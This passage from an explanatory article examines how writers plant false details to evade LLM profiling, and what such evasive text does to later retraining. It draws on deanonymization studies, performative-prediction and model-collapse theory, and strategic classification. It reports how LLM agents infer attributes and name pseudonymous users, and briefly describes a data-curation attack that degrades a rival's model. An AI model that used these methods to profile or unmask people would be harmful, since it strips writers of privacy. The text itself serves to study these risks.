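# When people write to deceive AI profiling: what happens to later training data and models

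## How models profile writers and how writing becomes training data

Attribute inference, or profiling, means predicting a fact about a writer, such as age, occupation or home town, from text that may not state it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do this well enough that some people now leave details out of what they write, or put false ones in. Developers train new models partly on text posted online, so some of this altered writing becomes training data. What the next model learns from it is an open question. No single study appears to have followed the whole process, from the first guess about a writer to the behaviour of a later model. The answer has to come from separate lines of work: theory, experiments with people, the history of credit and recommender systems, and training experiments on language models.

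Dana, an invented writer, is 31, lives in Hull in the north of England, and posts on a gardening forum under a pseudonym.

1. **Inference.** Dana pastes some of her old posts into a chatbot and asks what it can tell about their author. It answers that she is probably in her early thirties and from Hull. She had stated neither, but she had complained about bins left in the "tenfoot", a Hull word for the alley behind a row of houses, and had recalled getting her school exam results at 16 in the summer of the 2011 riots.
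2. **Distortion.** Dana dislikes this. In her next posts she writes that she is 58 and comes from Bristol, at the other end of the country. She goes on writing "tenfoot".
3. **Collection.** A program that copies public web pages saves the thread, and a developer adds it to a training set, if the site's rules and the developer's filters let it through.
4. **Retraining.** The developer trains a new model on newer data, which now includes Dana's posts and those of other people who did the same.

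Dana's later posts are evasive writing, which is text that an author deliberately changes so that a model infers less about them or infers something false.

### Claims and cues

Dana's false statements that she is 58 and from Bristol are claims, which are things a writer says outright about herself. She left the dialect word and the memory of 2011 unchanged. These are cues, which are anything else in the text that hints at a fact about its writer.

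A profiler can infer personal details that a writer never states. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) discusses a post that complains about traffic near the "Industrial Area roundabout", a mall that was crowded before the sunset prayer and the price of karak, a spiced tea. The writer also remembers watching the opening of the 2010 Asian Games after school. These details suggest Doha, which has a well-known district called Industrial Area, since the others fit the Gulf, and a schoolchild of 2010 is now roughly 28 to 33. Longer posting histories contain more of these cues. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) built a profiler that records which posts each guess is based on. On real Reddit histories, it got the user's age right in 80.8% of cases and sex in 88.5%, after the researchers had filtered out comments that gave the answer away. The typical guess cited only about 3% of a user's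 posts.

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, define the task formally. A user has true values y₁ … yₖ for k attributes. The attacker puts the user's text into a prompt, and the model returns a guess ŷⱼ for each attribute. The attacker wants to maximise

E[ Σⱼ 1(ŷⱼ = yⱼ) ],

the expected number of correct guesses, where 1(·) equals one if the guess matches the true value and zero if it does not. A writer defends herself by changing the text so that this number falls, either because the model guesses wrongly or because it refuses to guess. By this definition Dana has succeeded once the model answers "Bristol". The formula also takes the true value y for granted, which is harmless on paper. In a real dataset somebody has to supply it.

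When a writer's claims and cues disagree, the claims usually carry great weight. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports a test in which models had to infer a user's race. When Black users stated their race, Llama 3.1 and GPT-5.2 got it right more than 99% of the time, and the smaller OLMo 2 got it right 65% of the time. The effects of implicit cues varied widely, and OLMo 2 answered "White" to nearly all of them.

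*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested what three small open models infer when a user's stated identity conflicts with stereotypes. Simulated users introduced themselves as members of one group, then spent six rounds asking about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits stereotypically associated with another. The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify a user's group from a model's internal activity. The probes mostly indicated the stated group. But in Llama they indicated the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time, and in Gemma the stereotype outweighed the stated identity for several groups, including white and non-binary users. When asked directly for the user's gender or race, the models hardly ever named the stereotyped group. However, Gemma's responses to indirect requests, such as requests for advice in which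 gender mattered, did reflect the stereotype.

The claims in that experiment were true by design. A model in which cues override claims would catch Dana, but would also misjudge an honest man who likes designing clothes.

### From a profile to a name

Enough correct attributes can single out one person. The most detailed evidence comes from *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, February 2026). The study used 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and account handles, then gave a description of each user to an AI agent with web search. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 (67%). When it gave a name, it was right 90% of the time. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

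A second experiment tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. One language model summarised each account, and a search by similarity of meaning found the hundred closest candidates. Other models then chose among these and checked the choice. The system gave an answer only if its confidence score passed a threshold. With the threshold set for 99% precision, it found 45.1% of the true matches. An older method, which compares lists of attributes such as employers and programming languages, found 0.1%.

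These users were easy targets. They had published their identities, and Lermen and colleagues point out that people who do that may never have cared much about anonymity. The agent identified only a quarter of 36 Reddit users who discussed their careers. The amount of material also matters. In a test that linked accounts through the films they discussed, recall at 90% precision rose from 3.1% for users whose two accounts had one film in common to 48.1% for those with ten or more. The researchers argue that the rate of wrong answers should carry over to ordinary accounts even if recall does not. That is plausible for people who say little, but less obvious for people like Dana, because planted falsehoods can produce wrong answers, and the study removed details from its profiles without adding false ones.

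*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested whether planting false details makes people harder to identify. Wen and Li generated 822 interview transcripts from public information about real people, so they knew who each subject was. In 143 transcripts, they had a language model replace true details with plausible false ones of the same type. This changed less than 1% of the characters, but average accuracy in identifying the subjects fell from 75.1% to 34.2% across twelve model configurations. The strongest configuration still named 56.6% of the subjects. In some transcripts, the edits had missed a passage that carried the same information. In others, several reasoning models detected the contradictions but treated them as transcription errors and kept the candidate that the remaining details supported.

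This test provides limited evidence about Dana for two reasons. The falsifying model had a list of the subject's true attributes and worked through the transcript systematically, which few people would do with their own posts. Falsifying details also had little advantage over deleting them. When Wen and Li deleted the most identifying passages, accuracy fell to 35.1%, almost the same figure, though deletion changed about three times as much text.

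Profiling works well when a writer has left a long or distinctive record, but can work poorly otherwise. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, matched anonymous chatbot conversations to users' earlier ones. They re-identified at least one conversation for 50–75% of a small group of programmers but for at most about 10% of general chatbot users, while wrongly matching 10% of outsiders to known users. Automatically rewriting the text made almost no difference. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), researchers had the model Kimi guess users' traits from their conversations. It did better than always guessing the most common group only for gender and English proficiency.

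### What training keeps of a post

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. In training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the tokens that actually came next get a higher probability. The model learns which text tends to follow which. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the training text contains only examples of fluent language, with no labels marking statements as true or false.

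Suppose that 1,000 posts in the training data contain the word "tenfoot" and name the writer's home town, and that 950 of them truthfully name Hull. A model trained on these posts learns to give "Hull" a probability of about 95%. If 200 of the Hull writers then start naming other towns, a model trained on the new posts gives "Hull" a probability of about 75%. That figure correctly predicts what such people will write, but it underestimates the share who live in Hull by 20 percentage points, and the training procedure does not detect the error.

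### Whether later data can expose a lie

Some systems train on text paired with labels, which are the answers the system should learn to give. The source of a label largely determines whether a lie can ever be detected.

A lender's model has outcome labels, which depend on whether the borrower later repays the loan, not simply on what the applicant says. If many applicants start overstating their incomes, the next batch of data will include their defaults, and stated income will predict repayment less well than before, even if the lender never catches anyone lying.

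Age can have a label of this kind too. ChatGPT estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, and OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the user's stated age as one of several signals, along with the age of the account and the times of day when it is active. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system can move an account into the version for teenagers even if the user gave an adult birth date. Adults who object can prove their age to an outside company with a selfie or an identity document. That check could expose false birth dates, but unevenly, because a 15-year-old who has passed as an adult has no reason to take it, while a wrongly flagged adult does.

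Research on profiling mostly relies on self-reported labels. *SPARC* (2026) describes RedDust, a dataset that labels more than 300,000 Reddit users from what they disclosed about themselves. The Reddit histories that Khan and colleagues used take their labels from flair, the short tag that users can show next to their names. If Dana is 31 but her flair says 58, the dataset pairs a 31-year-old's cues with the label 58. A profiler that correctly answers 31 is then marked wrong, and a profiler trained on such data learns to answer 58. Khan and colleagues filtered users for stable labels, which should remove careless liars but keep consistent ones. Their accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with what people say about themselves. What people say may be close to the truth today, but if more of them lied, it would become less accurate without anyone noticing.

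Most of the text that trains a general language model has no label of either kind. Dana's false age is an ordinary string of tokens in a thread about roses. Only other text could reveal that it is false, such as an older post that gives a different age, or posts by many writers whose cues do not fit their claims.

### Three meanings of "the model believes"

When people say a model "believes" Dana is 58, they may mean a guess the model makes about her while processing her text, which need not outlast the conversation. It remains unsettled whether such guesses rely on a distinct internal representation of the user. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes that read a user's age, gender, education and social status from a Llama model's internal activity, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. But *How High Is 0.6?*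 (2026) reports that a simple classifier given only the wording of the conversations does about as well, at 0.92 to 0.98. The probes may have picked up the wording too, so their accuracy doesn't establish that the model has such a representation.

Models also learn associations about groups, such as "tenfoot" with Hull or formal prose with adults, and these are stored in the weights and affect every later guess. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) shows how such an association can mislead. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had answered an exam question about happiness, and the youngest wrote the most formal and cautious answer. When asked to match answers to ages, Claude Fable 5 placed the teenager correctly in 33 of 36 sessions, GPT-5.6 Sol in 20 of 40 and DeepSeek V4 in 4 of 42. Without a list of ages to choose from, every model did much worse. A reminder that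 writers adapt their style to their audience helped two of the stronger models and had no detectable effect on the three weakest. The study used only three texts, which Lee chose because they don't fit the usual associations with age, so it shows that such errors happen but not how common they are.

The third meaning is a fact about the world, for example that "tenfoot" is a Hull word. This includes facts about individuals. In the study by Wen and Li, three open models named 15–28% of the interviewees without any web search, evidently from what they had learned in training. Those were people with a public presence. A model is much less likely to retain a pseudonymous gardener's home town, stated in one or two posts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's article, argues that models will tend to get arbitrary facts wrong if they appear only once in training.

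Dana's lie can immediately make a guess about her wrong. It shifts the association between "tenfoot" and Hull only if many other people lie in similar ways, and changing a model's answers about Hull dialect would take a great many confused posts.

### What the new model might do

A retrained model can respond to the distortion in four ways. It can correct for the lie and recover the truth, discount stated ages and home towns by giving them less weight than before, or absorb the false statements as true. It can also become less accurate about everyone, because claims and cues have both become worse evidence. Comparing Dana with two people who have not lied shows how these responses differ.

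| The new model … | Dana, who claims to be 58 and from Bristol | An honest 58-year-old from Bristol | A Hull writer who uses "tenfoot" and names no town |
|---|---|---|---|
| corrects | right | right | right |
| discounts claims | right if her cues are strong | less certain | right |
| absorbs | wrong | right | less certain of Hull |
| loses accuracy generally | uncertain | less certain | less certain |

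Correction requires the most information, because the model needs some evidence of how false claims relate to true facts, either from outcome labels or from inconsistencies in the text. Discounting requires only a sign that claims have become unreliable, but the model then gives less weight to honest writers' claims too. Absorption can happen without any such sign. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites research in which lopsided training text made false continuations more probable than true ones, particularly when the correct fact was rare or worded inconsistently. A model can also respond differently to different details. For example, it might discount the ages that people state on forums but absorb the home towns they state.

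## Theory: what happens when a model is retrained on data it has influenced

Developers retrain models repeatedly, and each new model gives writers something new to react to, so a model's first response to distortion may not be its last. The theory of performative prediction covers such loops. A prediction is performative if it influences the thing it predicts, as when a navigation app sends so many drivers down an empty road that the road fills up. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a case closer to Dana's. A model predicts students' success partly from the number of books in their homes, and families who learn of this buy books, so the count is still accurate but becomes worse evidence about the student.

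### Stable models and best models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021; first appeared in 2020) set out the standard framework for this subject. It describes a model by its parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. Once a developer deploys the model, people react, and the data that follow have a distribution D(θ). The distribution map D assigns to each possible model the distribution of data it would bring about. For a profiler, D(θ) would be the distribution of all posts and labels that appear once writers know or suspect what model θ can infer about them.

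Retraining means choosing the parameters with the lowest average error on the data that the current model brought about:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θₜ).

Here z is one example and ℓ is the loss, a measure of the model's error on it. A stable point is a model that this step leaves unchanged. The best achievable model has the lowest average loss on the data it brings about, so D(θ) replaces D(θₜ) in the formula. Retraining never searches for that model, because each round treats the current data as fixed.

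Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show the difference between the stable model and the best one. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX. The true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, so ε measures how strongly the prediction shifts the true probability. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the best one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, θ is 0.222 for the stable model and 0.25 for the best one. When X = 1, the stable model predicts 72.2%, which is exactly right, while the best model predicts 75% although the true figure is 72.5%. The best model still has the lower average squared error, because its more extreme predictions make the coin more biased and so easier to predict. If predictions shift the probability in the opposite direction, with ε = −0.1, the best model has the smaller θ (0.167 against 0.182).

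Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, call these two routes to a low error learning (fitting the data as they are) and steering (pushing people towards data that are easier to fit). They compare stable points to echo chambers, in which "what we hear doesn't challenge our beliefs", and the comparison suits profiling well. If every Hull writer who uses "tenfoot" displays a false Bristol tag, whatever the model does, then a profiler trained on those tags is stable, because retraining returns the same model, which keeps placing these writers in Bristol.

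### When retraining settles down

Retraining may also never converge. Perdomo and colleagues construct a case that can be adapted to Dana's forum. Let θ be the probability that the model assigns to Hull when a post contains "tenfoot". If θ is one half or more, every writer who uses the word claims another town. If θ is lower, they all say Hull. When the model is retrained only on the newest posts, θ alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The best achievable value is one half, which is no more informative than a coin toss and is also unstable.

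The trouble comes from the jump at one half, where a tiny change in the model reverses everybody's behaviour. Perdomo and colleagues therefore limit how sharply people may react, and compare that limit with two properties of the loss:

- Sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data can move for a given change in the parameters. They measure the movement by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another, as if both were heaps of soil.
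- Curvature, γ, is a lower bound on how sharply the loss bends upwards around its minimum.
- Smoothness, β, is the fastest that the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change. A smoother loss has a smaller β.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable point θ*, whatever model it starts from. The distance to that point shrinks at least as fast as

‖θₜ − θ*‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵗ ‖θ₀ − θ*‖.

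If εβ/γ is 0.5, ten rounds remove more than 99.9% of the initial gap. High curvature keeps the new model close to the minimum for the current data, and low sensitivity means that deploying the model moves that minimum only a little. Perdomo and colleagues also show that if any one of the assumptions is dropped, there are cases in which retraining never converges. When the curvature condition holds, every stable point is within 2Lε/γ of every best model, where L is the maximum rate at which the loss can change with the data.

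This theorem doesn't transfer directly to language models, because the loss of a large neural network does not have the required curvature in its parameters. The distribution map also assumes that the same model always leads to the same data, regardless of which models were deployed before it. In reality, people on a forum who have learned that dialect reveals a home town will not forget this when a later model is worse at detecting it.

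*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known efficient algorithm (it is PPAD-complete). This is true even with squared error and data that shift linearly in response to the model. So when retraining fails under strong feedback, a cleverer procedure for finding a stable model is unlikely to help in general. A developer could add regularization, a penalty on large parameters that increases the curvature γ, until εβ/γ falls below 1 again, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

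In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid the difficulty by having the developer keep all the successive models and pick one at random for each prediction. The models must come from a no-regret procedure, meaning one whose average loss over time approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. The random mixture is then approximately stable, and the gap from exact stability shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. This result requires no assumption about how people respond.

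With a suitable loss function, retraining on all past data, instead of just the latest batch, is a no-regret procedure. In the "tenfoot" case, the model's values then run 1, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, and approach one half. The process is stable, but the model's predictions end up no better than chance, which is the general loss of accuracy described in the previous section.

These guarantees also depend on seeing the data that the model brings about. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies systems that observe outcomes only for the people they accept, as a lender sees repayments only from its borrowers. It shows that retraining on those outcomes alone can distort the procedure and undermine the guarantee of convergence. ChatGPT's age checks have a similar gap in the outcomes they observe. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar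 and colleagues, 2026) finds that the worst case for a developer who sees only a sample is that the sampled people fulfil the predictions while the wider population defies them. For a profiler, this could mean that the writers in its training set keep confirming its guesses while everyone else has learned to defeat them.

### A recursion for evasion

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, approaches strong feedback differently. He starts from the idea that some part of what a model predicts usually doesn't depend on the model. He calls this part the stable signal. On a video site, it might be a video's quality, as distinct from the extra viewing time it gets from the site's promotion.

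Write S(x) for the stable signal of a text x, and f(x) for the current model's prediction. Hardt assumes that once the model is in use, the average label for text x is

a·S(x) + b·f(x),

where a is the strength of the signal and b is the feedback strength. If b is positive, people move towards the prediction. Evasion makes b negative.

The developer now fits a new model by minimising the squared error plus a penalty d times the square of the prediction. Because the new model can take any value v for each text, the developer can solve the problem one text at a time. For a text whose average label is m, the best v minimises (v − m)² + d·v². Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(v − m) + 2dv = 0, so v = m/(1 + d). Putting in the assumed average label for m gives the recursion:

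next model = (a × stable signal + b × current model) / (1 + d).

The model stops changing at a·S/(1 + d − b). Each round multiplies the distance from that value by b/(1 + d), so the process converges only if |b| < 1 + d.

For example, let the prediction be how strongly the model associates "tenfoot" with Hull. A value of 1 is the association the labels would show if nobody reacted, and a negative value means the model treats the word as evidence against Hull. The signal strength a is 1 throughout.

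| Round | b = −0.5, d = 0 | b = −1.2, d = 0 | b = −1.2, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.133 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.24 | 0.773 |
| 3 | 0.625 | −0.488 | 0.048 |
| 4 | 0.688 | 1.586 | 0.628 |
| Limit | 0.667 | none | 0.370 |

With moderate evasion (b = −0.5), the model swings above and below two thirds of the original association before settling there. At that value, writers' reactions produce labels with the same association, so retraining no longer changes the model. With b = −1.2, the swings grow without limit. Writers distort so much that the next model treats "tenfoot" as a sign that someone is not from Hull, and writers then react to that error in the opposite direction.

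A penalty of d = 0.5 stops the swings, but it also shrinks the model's value below the association in the labels. At the limit, that association is 0.556 and the model's value is 0.370. With a larger penalty of d = 9, the value falls to 0.09 and the model barely uses the word. A developer who regularizes only to keep retraining stable can therefore make the model discount a cue that is still informative.

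Hardt also shows how a developer could undo the distortion, even if retraining doesn't converge. In his model, the developer can work out the feedback strength, b, from three successive versions. In the first column, the model's value fell by 0.5 and then rose by 0.25, so b = 0.25/(−0.5) = −0.5. The signal is then 0.5 − (−0.5 × 1) = 1, which is the association without any reaction.

Hardt points out that the recipe fails if the signal or the feedback changes from round to round, because the ratio of successive changes then no longer isolates b. This would happen if writers picked up better evasion tools between two versions of a model. Even when the recipe works, it recovers the part of the labels that doesn't depend on the model, and that part may not be true. Someone who has given a false birth year to every website since 2005 was not reacting to a profiler, so that lie is part of the stable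 signal.

### How far the recursion applies to profiling

Hardt's broadest conclusion is that retraining changes the size of the stable signal but not its direction, so the ranking of alternatives stays the same. The ranking is safe only if people react equally strongly to every prediction. This condition matters for profiling because a profiler often needs only to rank possible towns. Hardt also derives the case in which the feedback differs from text to text. The unpenalised model then settles at s(x)/(1 − b(x)), where s(x) is the stable part of the label and b(x) is the strength of the feedback.

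Evasion is likely to be uneven, since people hide the cues they know about. Suppose "tenfoot" has a signal of 1 and writers who have read about it react with b = −0.9. The model settles at 0.53 for that word. "Mafting", a Yorkshire word for hot weather, has a signal of only 0.7, but nobody thinks to hide it, so the model stays at 0.7. Retraining has discounted the cue that provoked the evasion, without anyone designing it to, and the weaker cue now ranks above the stronger one.

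Hardt's second remedy for strong feedback is to rescale the model to a fixed size after every round, keeping only its direction. He proves that this recovers the direction of the signal however strong the feedback is, unless the first model points exactly the opposite way. In his example, a platform's own ranking accounts for 90% of clicks and quality for 10%, yet repeated training still ends up following quality. But the theorem covers only zero or positive feedback. With a = 1 and b = −1.2, a model that starts out pointing in exactly the right direction has the value −0.2 in the next round, which rescaling turns into −1, the opposite direction. The round after that turns it back, and the model keeps flipping, so the guarantee does not extend to strong evasion.

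Hardt also proves that changes in the mix of texts do no harm, provided that no kind of text disappears altogether. If 900 more gardeners from Bristol join Dana's forum, posts that mention Bristol become more common, but each one still means what it meant before, so the optimal prediction for any given text stays the same. This result has limited relevance to evasion because it does not cover changes in who writes a given text. Hardt represents those changes with a formula for the average label, a·S(x) + b·f(x), which he assumes and does not derive.

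Evasion changes who writes a given text. Suppose that 900 people on the forum truthfully say they are from Bristol, and that 100 Hull writers then start saying the same. The statement used to be true every time but is now true 90% of the time. With n honest writers and e evaders, the share of true statements is n/(n + e). If e grows in proportion to the model's confidence, this share follows a curve instead of the straight line in Hardt's formula. Hardt extends the recursion to some curved responses, including those of ordinary yes-or-no classifiers, where it applies to the log-odds. The developer must then train with a loss that matches the curve, and so must know its shape in advance. Evasion can also break the condition about disappearing texts, because if every Hull writer stops using "tenfoot", new data contain nothing from which to learn what it means.

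Perdomo and colleagues' account of strategic behaviour fits Dana better. In it, people change the features the model uses, as far as is worthwhile, without changing the outcome it predicts. In their simulated credit market, applicants alter details such as their number of open credit lines, but repay or default just as they would have otherwise. Dana likewise stays 31 whatever she writes, but a profiler trained on self-reports has no independent record of her true age to learn from.

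### Generated text and model collapse

Hardt's treatment of language models relies on fewer assumptions about people. For any given context, meaning the text so far, let P* be the true distribution of the next token and Pₜ the current model's. The next training set contains a share s of text generated by the current model, and the rest is fresh human text. A model that fits this mixture exactly satisfies

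Pₜ₊₁ = (1 − s)·P* + s·Pₜ.

Each round therefore multiplies the gap between the model and the truth by s. Even if 80% of every new training set is generated text, only about 11% of the original gap remains after ten rounds. Any constant share of fresh human text will shrink the gap toward zero, and so will a share that declines slowly enough.

Developers also tend to keep old data, which Hardt finds makes convergence much slower. If a fraction r of the data added each round is fresh, the gap after t rounds is roughly proportional to t⁻ʳ. Going from 1 round to 100 cuts the gap by a factor of about 10 when r = 0.5, but only about 2.5 when r = 0.2.

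This result bears on a dispute about model collapse, the idea that models deteriorate when they learn from one another's output. The best-known evidence is from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, in successive rounds, each time on text generated by the previous round's model. Later models became worse at predicting real text and sometimes produced kinds of text that the first model never would have. Performance fell only slightly when each round included a random 10% of the original data.

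Rare text disappears first. An expression with a probability below one in M will appear less than once on average in a sample of M items. If the sample doesn't contain the expression, a model trained only on that sample cannot relearn it. A dialect word such as "tenfoot" might disappear this way even if nobody lies about where they live.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, object that the most alarming results come from experiments in which researchers discard all earlier data after every round, which no developer does. They also found eight definitions of collapse in the literature, some of which conflict. In one experiment on generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One research group called this collapse because the error had risen, while another disagreed because it had stopped rising.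 Under realistic conditions, Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose some rare material but not to decline catastrophically.

Most of the newer theory supports them on the main point. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied repeated fitting of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to a growing pool of real and generated data that nobody can tell apart. The fitted distribution eventually converges to the true one if each new batch contains any fixed share of real data. Convergence slows once more than half of each batch is generated, and becomes arbitrarily slow as that share approaches 100%. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, reached a similar conclusion for a broader class of models. They also fine-tuned a GPT model with 125 million parameters for 50 rounds. Its output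 degenerated and lost nearly all its variety when there was no real text, but with 10% real text in each round, its variety held up and its predictions of unseen Wikipedia text kept improving.

Other researchers are less optimistic. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small fixed shares of real data are not enough and that avoiding collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that truncation, one source of error in image generators, is enough on its own to make them drift steadily away from the true distribution, even when they receive fresh data in every round. Hardt's calculation excludes such errors by assuming that every model fits its data exactly. A constant supply of human text seems to prevent the worst outcomes, but it does not guarantee an accurate model after a realistic number of rounds, least of all for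 rare words.

### Adding distorted text

In all of this work on collapse, the remedy is human text, but evasive writing is also human text. Wang and colleagues prove that if the supposedly real data are biased in the same way in every round, the model converges to the biased distribution.

A small extension of Hardt's formula puts a number on this. The extension is this reference's own and does not come from his paper. Suppose that every training set has three sources: a share s of text generated by the current model, a share m of distorted human text with a fixed distribution B, and honest human text for the rest. Then

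Pₜ₊₁ = (1 − m − s)·P* + m·B + s·Pₜ.

Setting Pₜ₊₁ equal to Pₜ and solving gives the limit:

P = [ (1 − m − s)·P* + m·B ] / (1 − s).

The weight of distorted text in the model therefore approaches m/(1 − s), where m is the share of distorted text in each training set and s is the share of generated text. If m is 2% and s is 50%, a model that starts with no distortion reaches 2% after one round, then 3%, then 3.5%, and approaches 4%. If s were 80%, the limit would be 10%.

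The model ends up with the same proportion of distortion as the human text it learns from. In the first example, that proportion is 4%, because half of the training set is human text and 2 parts in 50 of that half are distorted. It therefore isn't quite right to say that generated text amplifies the lies, but generated text cannot dilute them for long either, because the model reproduces them in its own output.

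The calculation applies to each context separately, and the share of evasive posts can be much higher in one context than overall. Evasive posts may be a negligible fraction of the web but still make up a fifth of the posts that contain "tenfoot" and name a home town. In that context, the model would also converge to a fifth.

Old data slow the process. Suppose a developer starts with an undistorted archive ten times as large as each round's additions, never discards anything, and adds text in the same proportions as before (2% distorted, half generated). After ten rounds, the distorted share of the model is still only about 1.2%, well below the eventual 4%. An archive from before people began to evade profilers would protect a model for some time. Keeping old data would also delay recovery if people later stopped lying.

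The formula treats B as fixed, but real evaders would change their lies as models changed, and some might choose their distortions for maximum effect. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) studies a related attack, in which a company recruits users to select generated content in ways that pull a rival's model away from what its real users want. The attacks are designed to work on a limited budget, so a fixed m may understate the effect of a coordinated group.

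Wang and colleagues also show that the model converges to the truth if the bias in successive batches of human data shrinks in proportion to t^(-q). Its error then shrinks at a rate set by the smallest of three exponents: q, the share of human data, and the speed at which the model would learn from clean data. If q is zero, the bias does not shrink, and neither a better model nor more human text with the same distortion can make up for that. The incoming text has to become more honest, or the developer has to correct it before training.

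## Theory: what deliberate distortion does to the information in text

A developer can correct distorted text before training only if the text still contains enough information about the truth. If every writer on a forum added exactly five years to her age, every stated age would be false, but a reader who knew of the habit could subtract five and recover all the true ages. Economists and computer scientists have studied when such corrections work, mostly with loan or college applicants in mind. Success depends largely on whether everyone distorts the data by the same amount.

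### Gaming a published rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard model as a game between "Jury", who builds a classifier, and "Contestant", who represents the people it classifies.

1. Jury publishes a classifier f, which gives each set of features x a value of +1 (accept) or −1 (reject).
2. Each person sees f and may change her features from x to y at a cost c(x, y). She chooses the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y).
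3. Jury gains whenever the verdict matches the right answer for the person's original features.

A rejected person gains 2 if her classification changes from −1 to +1, so she changes her features only if she can get accepted at a cost below 2. Jury knows the cost function, so it can predict who will change their features and choose f accordingly.

The example of parents who buy books to get a child into a school comes from this paper. Suppose that children from homes with at least 100 books are the ones who will do well, and that each extra book costs a family 0.04. A family will then buy up to 49 books to get in, but not 50. If the school admits everyone with 100 books, families that started with as few as 51 get in. If it requires 149, a family with 100 books buys 49 more, a family with 99 gives up, and the school makes no mistakes. However, families with 100 to 148 books now have to buy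 more to get a place they already deserved.

Hardt and colleagues prove that Jury can efficiently get close to the best possible result if each state has its own price and a person changing states pays the difference. For costs in general, even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. In tests on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when they assumed only a little gaming and got the spammers' costs somewhat wrong.

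The school's solution works because every family pays the same price per book. It also has to start from honest examples, which self-reported labels may not provide.

### Hiding is a different aim

The standard model fits a 15-year-old who wants ChatGPT to treat him as an adult, because he wants one particular answer and the developer knows which. It fits Dana less well, because she would be equally happy if a model guessed 58, guessed 19 or declined to guess. She has no particular answer to aim for, so the developer can't tell from the rule which way she will lie.

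In models of hiding, the user often moves first. In *Privacy Games* (2014), she chooses a disguise p(o|s), the probability of showing o when her secret is s. The adversary knows the disguise and how common each secret is, and picks the inference rule with the smallest expected error. The user therefore looks for a disguise that protects her even from an adversary who knows exactly how it works. *AttriGuard* (2018) extends this approach to attribute inference, where what a person publishes differs in kind from what she wants to hide. The disguise is then a table with a row and a column for every possible version of the public data. Such a table is feasible for a short list of locations but not for text, because every possible post would need its own row.

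A predictable lie offers no protection from such a reader. If all Hull writers claimed Bristol and all Bristol writers claimed Hull, the reader would swap the two. A different paper with the same title, *Privacy Games* (2014), analyses a small game in which an agent of one of two types wants a coupon that suits her type but dislikes revealing which type she is. She has essentially two options, which are to send the same signal whatever her type, or to tell the truth with a fixed probability, between a half and one, that is the same for both types. On Dana's forum, everyone would have to name the same town or toss the same weighted coin to decide whether to tell the truth. Real writers are unlikely to do either, because some lie a lot, some a little and many not at all.

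### Uneven distortion

Suppose half the writers on a forum add ten years to their age and the other half add none. The average claim is five years too high, so subtracting five from every claim corrects the average. But honest writers then look five years too young and the others five years too old, which leaves an error with a standard deviation of five years. Someone who sees only a claim of 45 can't tell whether the writer is 45 or 35.

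The reader can reduce the error slightly by giving the claims less weight. If true ages have a standard deviation of 12 years and lying is unrelated to age, the best linear estimate moves each corrected age about 15% of the way towards the average, which lowers the error to 4.6 years.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study this problem in general. In their model, each person has a natural action η, which is what she would do if nobody based decisions on it, and a gaming ability γ, which is how strongly she responds to a given incentive. The designer of the rule sees only

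x = η + mβγ,

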